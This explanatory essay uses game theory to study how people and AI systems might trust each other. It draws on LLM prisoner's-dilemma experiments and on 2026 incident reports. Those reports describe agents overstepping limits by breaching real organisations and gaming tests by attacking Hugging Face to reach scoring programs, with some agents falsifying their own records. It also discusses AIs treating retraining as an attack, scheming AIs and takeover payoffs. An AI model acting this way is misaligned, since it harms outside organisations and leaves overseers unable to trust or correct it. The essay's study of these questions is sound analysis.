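Fontana and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. An opponent that defects at random in 10% of rounds behaves just like one that always means to cooperate but errs 10% of the time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people when the opponent seldom defected, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Llama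 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first, and that their behaviour changed at a defection rate of about 30%. The opponents did not respond to the models' moves, so the experiment cannot show whether forgiveness would have restored cooperation.

### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven evolutionary tournaments that used Axelrod's payoffs. Most of the tournaments also included ten classic strategies, among them tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The prompt gave the model the payoffs, the chance of ending and the moves so far, with an instruction to maximise its total score. Every move took effect as chosen, but one of the programs moved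 at random.

When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, most matches lasted a single round, so the cooperation rates mainly reflect opening moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2%. When the chance was 10%, GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 88% of its moves and Gemini in 85%. Gemini apparently opened with cooperation only when the match was likely to last.

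The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two simple programs, one that plays at random and one that tries to infer its partner's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
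| Both cooperated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Only the model cooperated | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

The second row measures forgiveness, which varied with the opponents. In an earlier tournament with all ten classic strategies and the same chance of a match ending, GPT-4o-mini cooperated only 15.5% of the time after a partner had exploited it, and Gemini only 3.4%.

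In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population in every phase. Forgiveness rose from 15.5% to 23.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.4% to 11.0% for Gemini. The researchers suggest that Gemini had learned to forgive random defections. But the models had no memory of earlier matches, and the prompt did not describe the other players. The change must have come from the moves within each match or from chance, which can't be ruled out because each tournament ran only once. The increase doesn't show that the models adjusted to a known error rate, as people did in the Harvard experiment.

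### Conceding during a lock-in

The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to measuring unprompted concessions. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated about 40% of the time after mutual defection, and the other two models did so about 15% of the time. These figures cover every round that followed mutual defection, whether it had lasted one round or ten, so they do not show how the models behave in a long lock-in.

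The table also shows roughly how each model would respond to a concession. When Gemini had cooperated in the previous round, its partner's last move changed its cooperation rate by 90 percentage points (99.2% against 9.1%). When Gemini had defected, the difference was less than one point (15.9% against 15.1%). For GPT-4o-mini the difference fell from 52 points to 16, and for Claude 3 Haiku from 36 to 25. The earlier formula for the value of a concession assumed that a partner is as responsive in a lock-in as in better times. These models were less responsive after defecting, especially Gemini, although it reciprocated most strictly while cooperation lasted.

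Suppose Ann is stuck in mutual defection with one of these models, and the model reacts only to the previous round, with the frequencies in the table. The next table gives her expected total for the rest of the match if each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, ignoring the 30-round limit.

| Ann's plan | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep defecting | 19.0 | 30.0 | 15.7 |
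| Cooperate once, then defect | 19.0 | 29.9 | 15.1 |
| Cooperate from now on | 23.4 | 26.9 | 19.0 |

A single concession gains Ann nothing with any of the three models. If she keeps cooperating, she does better with GPT-4o-mini and even with Gemini, although Gemini may take about six rounds after her first concession to start cooperating. This supports Osgood's advice to continue for a considerable time without a response. With Claude 3 Haiku she would earn the most by defecting throughout, because it forgives so readily. By the earlier formula, a player with these payoffs can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

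These estimates are rough. The models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves in this tournament, so the figures for the other outcomes are based on far fewer cases. They also combine all opponents, including the random program, whose play forgiveness could not change. A model that recognised a sincere partner might respond better than these averages suggest.

### How far wording and training explain the results

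GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues reordered the options, relabelled them, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. The sentence about mistakes did change its play, but it also gave GPT-4 new information about the other player.

Other results depend on details that should not matter to a player who only wants points. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) describes GPT-4o as fairly stable across languages, but it cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the size of the payoffs also matters, even though doubling every payoff leaves a prisoner's dilemma strategically unchanged.

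*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests four newer models for this problem: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat and three simpler programs, with thirty runs for each version of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes the same game with different personas, instructions and ways of presenting past moves. It argues that researchers should check whether a result survives such changes before drawing scientific conclusions from it.

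Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model the same prompt, so most of the difference between Claude and Gemini probably comes from how their developers trained them, though some text-generation settings also differed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that how much models cooperate varies by developer and by generation, so a result for Claude 3 Haiku is a poor guide to later Claude models.

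The models' training text also included discussions of the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned rather than repeated this material, partly because Gemini adapted its play to the chance that the game would end. But textbooks that recommend tit-for-tat for long games also explain that short games favour defection, so Gemini could have learned both from its training text.

Several studies suggest that language models often cooperate on the first move, but the studies differ on how forgiving the models are. Only Akata and colleagues told a model about errors. In all of these studies, the model plays for points, knows the rules and sees every move correctly.

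### Accident, misunderstanding or intent

In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) had acted against real organisations during their hacking tests. The incidents look alike from outside, but investigators could tell them apart by comparing what people had told the agents, what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and how they behaved when new evidence appeared.

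Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. In passages quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that the prompt always described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In game terms, people made the first error by providing an open environment when they meant to provide a closed one, and the models then misread where they were.

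The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. A second post by Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. All 19 actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

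According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, so the agents may have misunderstood what AISI would allow. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI on "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". The gap in the instructions is a less convincing excuse if an agent was hiding what it did.

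The evidence of intent is strongest in the OpenAI case. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their reasons. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared with one another without permission.

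### How METR inferred motives

The obvious explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests. METR concluded that most were after something else. It used AI tools to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were the most common:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
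| Information about the program that would score the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand or reach the scoring program, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, so they looked for another way to make the scoring program pass them.

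The instructions ruled out unintended methods, and in the reasoning that METR examined, agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Neither an accident nor a misunderstanding about what people would allow therefore explains this behaviour. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did so.

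However, an agent can intend to break a rule without intending to harm people. METR found little reasoning about how to avoid being caught by people, and the agents mostly seemed to want a passing score. They may also have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training the agents to collaborate might explain this, but METR did not investigate the causes in training. Similarly, a deliberate defection in the games does not show whether the player would prefer mutual cooperation.

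METR also relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because its staff could not read so many long records themselves. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, the first analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second analysis suggested that even the first had exaggerated the problem. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied. Some of the agents it was investigating had also falsified small parts of their own records.

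Better records would make such judgments easier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep the information investigators need, and notes that an agent's written reasoning can help identify the cause of an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second question matters most for predicting the next move, but one incident isn't enough to answer it. One of the investigators acknowledged in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), that even a specialist's expectations can be wrong.

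### When AI systems misread people

Anthropic's models mistook real systems for a test because people had told them it was a test. Evidence to the contrary did not always correct the mistake. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

The news site The State of AI describes a model that was about to publish harmful software. The model first reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was 2026. When automated scanners began to install the software, the model took them for part of the exercise. This resembles the biased misreading that Osgood described between rival states. Anthropic did not accept the false belief as a full excuse and said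 the model's conduct was unacceptable whatever it believed.

METR's account describes a different misreading. The OpenAI agents mostly knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, but they overestimated how closely the test would examine them. They had already worked out the answers that would earn a passing score, but believed that a second check of their records would reject answers they had obtained improperly. Much of their misconduct, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up. An agent that expects strict supervision may behave better, or it may try harder to get around the supervision.

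Models can also suspect a test that nobody has announced. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test more often after an experimental training run. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they thought they were being tested. People who see good behaviour in a test may therefore expect more cooperation than they will get in real use.

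### What the evidence says about misreading rates

The game experiments show how strongly a model responds to what it sees. They don't measure A (how often a side mistakes a concession for a hostile act) or B (how often it mistakes a hostile act for a concession), because the models saw every move correctly.

The incidents provide some evidence about B when people are interpreting the behaviour of AI systems. Anthropic found its six runs only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure, so people had apparently taken them for ordinary tests. That shows B is above zero, but to estimate it, Anthropic would also need to know how many harmful runs people noticed at the time and how many its review missed. The incidents provide even less evidence about A, because investigators start with harm and look for its cause, so they do not come across cases in which people took harmless or helpful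 behaviour for an attack.

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the 20.6% figure in tests, where a model that suspects a test is right, so the figure is not A for AI systems reading people. A model misreads people when they are sincere and it thinks they are testing it. If the model were just as suspicious outside tests, it would voice doubt about roughly one sincere offer in five, but it would never do so if it could tell tests from real situations perfectly. It may also have suspicions that affect what it does but don't appear in its reasoning.

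None of these findings comes from a lasting relationship between people and an AI system. Payne and Alloui-Cros's models kept no memory from one match to the next, and most matches ended within ten rounds. The OpenAI agents ran for days, but people did not respond to their moves until the attack was well under way. OpenAI has since deactivated the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so there will be no later rounds in which either side can learn how the other had read it.

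## Which approach suits relations between people and AI systems

Nobody has yet observed a long relationship between people and an AI system in which each side could learn how the other responds. The choice between unprompted concessions and tit-for-tat therefore rests on theoretical models and argument. Much of the argument concerns future AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The choice also matters for present systems, because later systems may learn how developers treated earlier ones.

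### People and a misaligned AI as players

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model people and a misaligned AI as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. (This is the philosopher Simon Goldstein, not Joshua Goldstein, who studied event data.) An attack is any attempt to disable the other side permanently. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals.

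| | AI ignores people | AI attacks people |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the AI | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack the AI | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

These payoffs are a thousand times those in Axelrod's tournaments, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But a successful attack ends the game, so neither side can rely on tit-for-tat to deter one.

Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AIs into this position. An AI is its developer's property. It cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may delete it at will. Threatening it with penalties would add little deterrence, because it already expects the worst.

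One possible concession is a right not to be deleted or retrained. In the model, people can use this right to persuade an AI to obey them only if the arrangement gives the AI more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting and still gives people more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both are possible if people can take 5,000 from an AI that doesn't resist, but not if they can take only 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because they lose whatever the AI gains from it. In the donation game's terms, b equals c, so people gain nothing from such a concession even if the AI returns it in full.

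Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes, which would benefit both sides. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but not a promise not to attack, because no court would remain after a successful attack. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, each will have gained 5,001 points after 1,667 trades, more than a successful attack would bring.

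This calculation ignores the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just raise the number of trades required, but it also caps their total value. If another trade follows each one with probability w, trade is worth 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance of trade ending is below 0.06% after each trade. An AI that had already earned 5,000 might also be able to attack and keep its earnings, so only the trade it still expects can restrain it.

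Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side may attack because it expects the other to. This is an assurance game. Let V be the value of continued trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side will cooperate. The expected value of cooperating is pV and that of attacking is 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so a side should cooperate only if p is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). If V is 5,001, a side must be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. If V is 6,000, it must be 50% sure, and if V is 14,000, only 10%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights could reduce the fear of attack by signalling that people intend to trade, much as a costly concession does in Kydd's model.

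Extensions of the model let the payoffs depend on how much the two sides need each other. Suppose peace is worth 4,000 to each side and mutual attack 500. An unopposed attack is worth only 2,000 to people and 3,000 to the AI, because the attacker destroys things it relies on. People should then cooperate if they think the AI is at least 20% likely to cooperate, and the AI should cooperate if it thinks people are at least 33% likely to. Now suppose the AI needs people less, so that peace is worth 3,500 to each side and an unopposed attack is worth 3,000 to people and 4,000 to the AI. The AI now does better by attacking, whatever people do. People who know this will attack too, although they would rather have peace. The first case might apply while an AI depends on its developer's computers, and the second once it can run elsewhere.

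Adding options can also change the outcome. A government might give an AI computing power in stages while people keep control of power stations and data centres, and the AI might make itself too useful to remove. In one set of payoffs, both sides do best when they choose these options. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but neither side would lose by abandoning it first. That is true only on the assumption that safeguards protect people from an attack as well as attacking first would.

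### Going first, forgiving and standing firm

Developers already move first when they decide what an AI learns, what it may do and what happens when it misbehaves. If a developer only tests, restricts and retrains its models, they have no way to find out whether the developer would keep a bargain, because one that intended to break it could behave the same way. Waiting for the AI to prove itself also has a drawback if the AI comes to need people less over time. Developers therefore have good reason to make an early concession, but it has to be one that an untrustworthy developer would be reluctant to copy. Giving up useful tests, or putting money where the developer cannot take it back, is better evidence than a statement of goodwill, which any developer could easily make.

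Generosity matters more once something has gone wrong. Suppose nine in ten violations are misunderstandings, as when Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of a simulation. If people treat every violation as hostile, nine in ten of their harsh responses will be directed at an AI that meant to cooperate. It may conclude that people are hostile, or that it should hide its mistakes. The OpenAI agents tried to get past a check they had imagined, which suggests that expecting strictness can itself cause trouble.

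People also have less need than a generous tit-for-tat player to forgive at random, because they can often read an AI's reasoning and records. In the laboratory, players who could see each other's intentions needed less leniency. People can let a misunderstanding pass and respond to a deliberate violation. They can also correct the cause without punishing anyone, for example by closing an internet connection they had left open by mistake.

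The argument for strictness gets stronger as the stakes rise. Suppose again that one violation in ten is deliberate. Forgiving an accident avoids a quarrel that would do 1 unit of harm, while forgiving a deliberate violation does L units of harm. Without better evidence of which violations are deliberate, forgiving is better on average only if L is below 9. L may be that low when a model reads a file it should have left alone, but probably not when it copies itself to an outside server.

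A good record may be weak evidence that an AI will keep cooperating. An AI that intends to cooperate only while it is weak behaves just like a trustworthy one until it is strong. By Bayes' rule, even a thousand cooperative rounds during the weak period do not change the odds of its being one rather than the other.

But strictness deters an AI only if people would treat it better for behaving well. If a developer would replace the AI however it behaves, the developer's responsiveness is zero, no matter how severe the punishment. So a strict policy also needs to reward cooperation in a way the AI can recognise and believe.

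### Telling an offer from a test

AI systems have good reason to doubt what people offer them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* describes how developers routinely lie to models in tests and control most of what models see, and how a customer can pretend to be the developer.

This doubt can make a concession not worth making, because a concession is worthwhile only if the other side's effective responsiveness is above c/b. Suppose an AI's underlying responsiveness is 0.9, but it mistakes 99 of every 100 genuine offers for tests. Its effective responsiveness is then 0.009, and an offer is worth making only if the benefit is more than 111 times the cost. If the AI mistook only one in five, about the rate at which a model voiced suspicion in the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the benefit would need to be only about 1.4 times the cost.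 Suspicion is probably much higher for an unusual offer, such as payment for a confession, because researchers running tests have so far had more reason than sincere developers to make such offers.

Lukas Finnveden proposed that developers adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with their AIs. Forethought used his proposal to draft a policy for an imaginary company. The company chooses a pair of tags to mark the start and end of a passage, and promises not to lie to its models between them. Only a few designated staff may use the tags. Filters remove them from everyone else's messages, the company logs every use, and a compliance officer publishes a report each quarter.

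The filters have to be very good because tests may vastly outnumber real offers. Suppose an AI receives 999 false offers for every real one, and every real offer carries the tags. If 1% of the false offers also carry them, a tagged offer has only about a 9% chance of being real. If one false offer in ten thousand carries them, the chance is about 91%. A few careless or dishonest uses could therefore make the tags unreliable for everyone.

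The AI also has to believe the policy exists, since a developer could invent one as part of a test. Forethought would include in the training data both public discussion of the policy and internal records of how staff had used the tags and broken the rules. It thinks advanced models might be able to tell such material from a forgery, but nobody can be sure. The material takes years to accumulate, which is a reason to start before there is an important offer to make.

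Honesty limits the tests researchers can run, because they learn how models behave by putting them in invented situations. In some tests, a model may not know which company trained it or even that it is an AI, so it cannot know about the tags. The draft forbids all false offers of cooperation in these tests. It makes an exception for models that must withstand any possible input. The company may lie to these models between the tags, but must first train them not to trust the tags.

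One early experiment shows how hard it is to separate offers from tests. Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal whether it objected to its training, and he kept the main promises. But the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. An Anthropic employee explained the full situation only after Claude asked for more information.

Forethought also suggests compensating AIs for harm they suffer from helping people, especially if people deceived them. An AI that loses nothing by believing a false offer has less need to tell it from a real one. For now, the draft only states an intention to compensate them and requires the company to save the models and records it would need to do so later. An AI that cares only about the near future would gain nothing from this.

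### Deals with a misaligned AI

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers what to offer an AI that may already be working against its developer. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals. The proposal concerns early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

The developer would ask such an AI to show that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until investigators with better tools could check whether the AI had kept its side. The AI might accept because it expects more capable models to replace it soon, and those models may not share its goals.

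Suppose the AI values full control of the future at 1,000 and has a 1% chance of gaining it by staying hidden, which makes staying hidden worth 10. The AI should accept a deal that offers a reward worth 50 if it thinks the chance of receiving the reward is above 20%. If it puts that chance at one in a thousand, even a reward worth as much as full control adds only 1 to the deal's expected value. A larger reward can make up for moderate doubt, but not for a firm belief that the offer is a test. Redwood Research adds that an implausibly high offer may be less credible.

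Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for the developer. The AI may reveal that it is misaligned and then, by default, forget the conversation, while the developer keeps what it learned. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers promise to compensate a model for revealing itself. It also recommends immediate payment in deals where a model can show an immediate improvement. These immediate deals resemble the small early steps of Osgood's GRIT, because they let a developer build a record of kept promises before it asks an AI to take a large risk.

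People can misread the AI's side of the deal too. A model that has read about such deals might claim to be a schemer when it isn't, or agree to terms it will not remember in other conversations. Redwood Research proposes paying only if the AI was scheming and able to help. This protects the developer from paying for false confessions, but it leaves the AI dependent on a judgment people will make much later.

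### Whether an AI would keep its promises

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* is part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. It considers a bargain in which people let an AI grow into a superintelligence, far more capable than they are, and the AI promises them a share of what it gains. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for the AI to keep its promise. People sometimes keep promises against their own interest because evolution gave them a rough instinct for honour, and training is unlikely to produce the same instinct in an AI. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because people could no longer punish it, just as players can't punish a betrayal in the last round of a repeated game.

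They add that even a sincere promise would not be enough, because people cannot tell it from a false one. They compare the situation to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. If the dealers know that he cannot tell which cars work, they will offer him the broken ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could trust each other. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, wrote programs that could read each other's code. One, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and two FairBots cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But people cannot read an AI's mind in this way, and they would also need to know what it will want once it is far more capable. A young AI may make a sincere promise and not feel bound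 by it later, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Part of this objection does not apply to Redwood Research's proposal, which concerns AIs likely to be replaced before they become powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. A developer can also immediately check some of what it receives in a deal, such as a report of a security flaw. For what it cannot check immediately, delayed payment gives the AI a reason to want people to stay in control, but only if the AI trusts them to pay.

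Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs may have a selfish reason to keep trading even after they surpass people at every task. An AI whose time is valuable enough gains by leaving some work to people and concentrating on what it does best. They concede that rights will do little good if people eventually have nothing worth trading, and their model excludes AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. These replies support smaller deals, made while people can still verify the results or withhold payment, but not the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares attack.

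For now, the AI has more reason to worry about broken promises than people do. A developer can take an AI's confession and then delete the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. They think people should only make promises to an AI that they intend to keep, even in research and whether or not the AI is conscious.

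### Where the game does not fit

In the games, Ann could not change Ben's strategy. A developer can retrain an AI that responds badly, which may be easier than winning it over. But Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack, because it can erase a misaligned AI's goals. The AI may therefore see what its developer considers routine maintenance as the worst kind of defection. An honesty policy could not resolve this conflict, because the AI would not be misreading anything. The conflict disappears if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. But Forethought points out that it is unclear what cooperating with a fully corrigible model would mean, since the model would presumably have no desires of its own.

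Correction during training also works differently from punishment in a game. Ben cooperates after a punishment because he expects another one if he defects. Training changes the model itself, making it less likely to repeat whatever lowered its score, which may not be the behavior the developer meant to discourage. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race. An AI that loses points whenever people notice a violation may learn either to obey the rule or to hide its violations.

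Memory is another difference, because copies of a model often begin each conversation knowing nothing of earlier ones. A concession to one copy therefore affects the others only if they learn of it. If a tenth of them learn of it, an underlying responsiveness of 0.9 falls to 0.09 across conversations, far below the threshold of one third when b = 3 and c = 1. Redwood Research suggests giving later copies a summary of the deal or training them on documents about it. In both cases, the AI has to rely on the other player for its account of the earlier rounds.

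The models also treat people as one player, although an AI deals with many developers, customers and officials. A developer that keeps its word can still suffer from others' lies. For this reason, Forethought asks companies in its draft to filter out one another's tags.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that some losses are permanent, whereas the formula for the value of a concession assumes small, recurring stakes. A concession otherwise worth 1 on average is not worth making if it also carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 100,000, because that risk adds an average loss of 10. A developer should therefore choose concessions partly by what an AI could do with them. A promise not to lie about deals gives the AI no new power, but unsupervised access to a company's servers does. Salib and Goldstein similarly would give AIs the right to make contracts and own property, but not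 the right to copy or improve themselves freely, or a comprehensive right to privacy.

### Four combinations of misreading

The best approach to small, recurring matters depends on who misreads whom. The table uses the earlier formula for the value of one extra cooperative move, with b = 3 and c = 1. Without misreading, the AI's responsiveness is 0.9 and people's is 0.8. A side that rarely misreads mistakes 5% of cooperative acts for hostile ones and 5% of hostile acts for cooperative ones. A side that often misreads mistakes 60% of cooperative acts for hostile ones and 10% of hostile acts for cooperative ones.

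| AI misreads people | People misread the AI | Value to people of a concession | Value to the AI of a cooperative act | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Little | +3.4 | +2.8 | Go first, then answer in kind with some forgiveness |
| Little | Much | +1.8 | −0.3 | Make safe concessions and improve their records |
| Much | Little | −0.2 | +1.4 | Make offers recognisable and forgive misunderstandings |
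| Much | Much | −0.2 | −0.3 | Reduce misreading before relying on either approach |

When either side misreads the other, the misread side loses its reason to cooperate. Better monitoring is usually a defence against a hostile AI, but it also gives a well-behaved AI more reason to keep behaving well.

If both sides rarely misread each other, then under the ceiling given earlier, people could forgive up to 63% of the small violations they see without making it profitable for the AI to defect. They should start well below that, because they know less about the AI's costs and benefits than the formula assumes.

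Forgiveness is a poor remedy when people often misread what the AI does. In the second row of the table, people's responses depend so little on the AI's actions that even strict tit-for-tat would not give it a selfish reason to cooperate. Forgiving more would make their responses depend on its actions even less. People need to find out what happened before they punish or forgive. They still benefit from making concessions in this row, but only while the AI keeps returning them, and the AI would do better if it stopped.

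If people read an AI well but the AI misreads them, they can see that many of its violations come from misunderstandings. Harsh responses would probably add to the confusion. Offers would mostly fail too, so tags, clear instructions and a record of kept promises should come before any large concession.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed began in the fourth row, with each side misreading the other. Anthropic moved to the third row when it reviewed its records, but the models still had no better way to tell a test from the real world.
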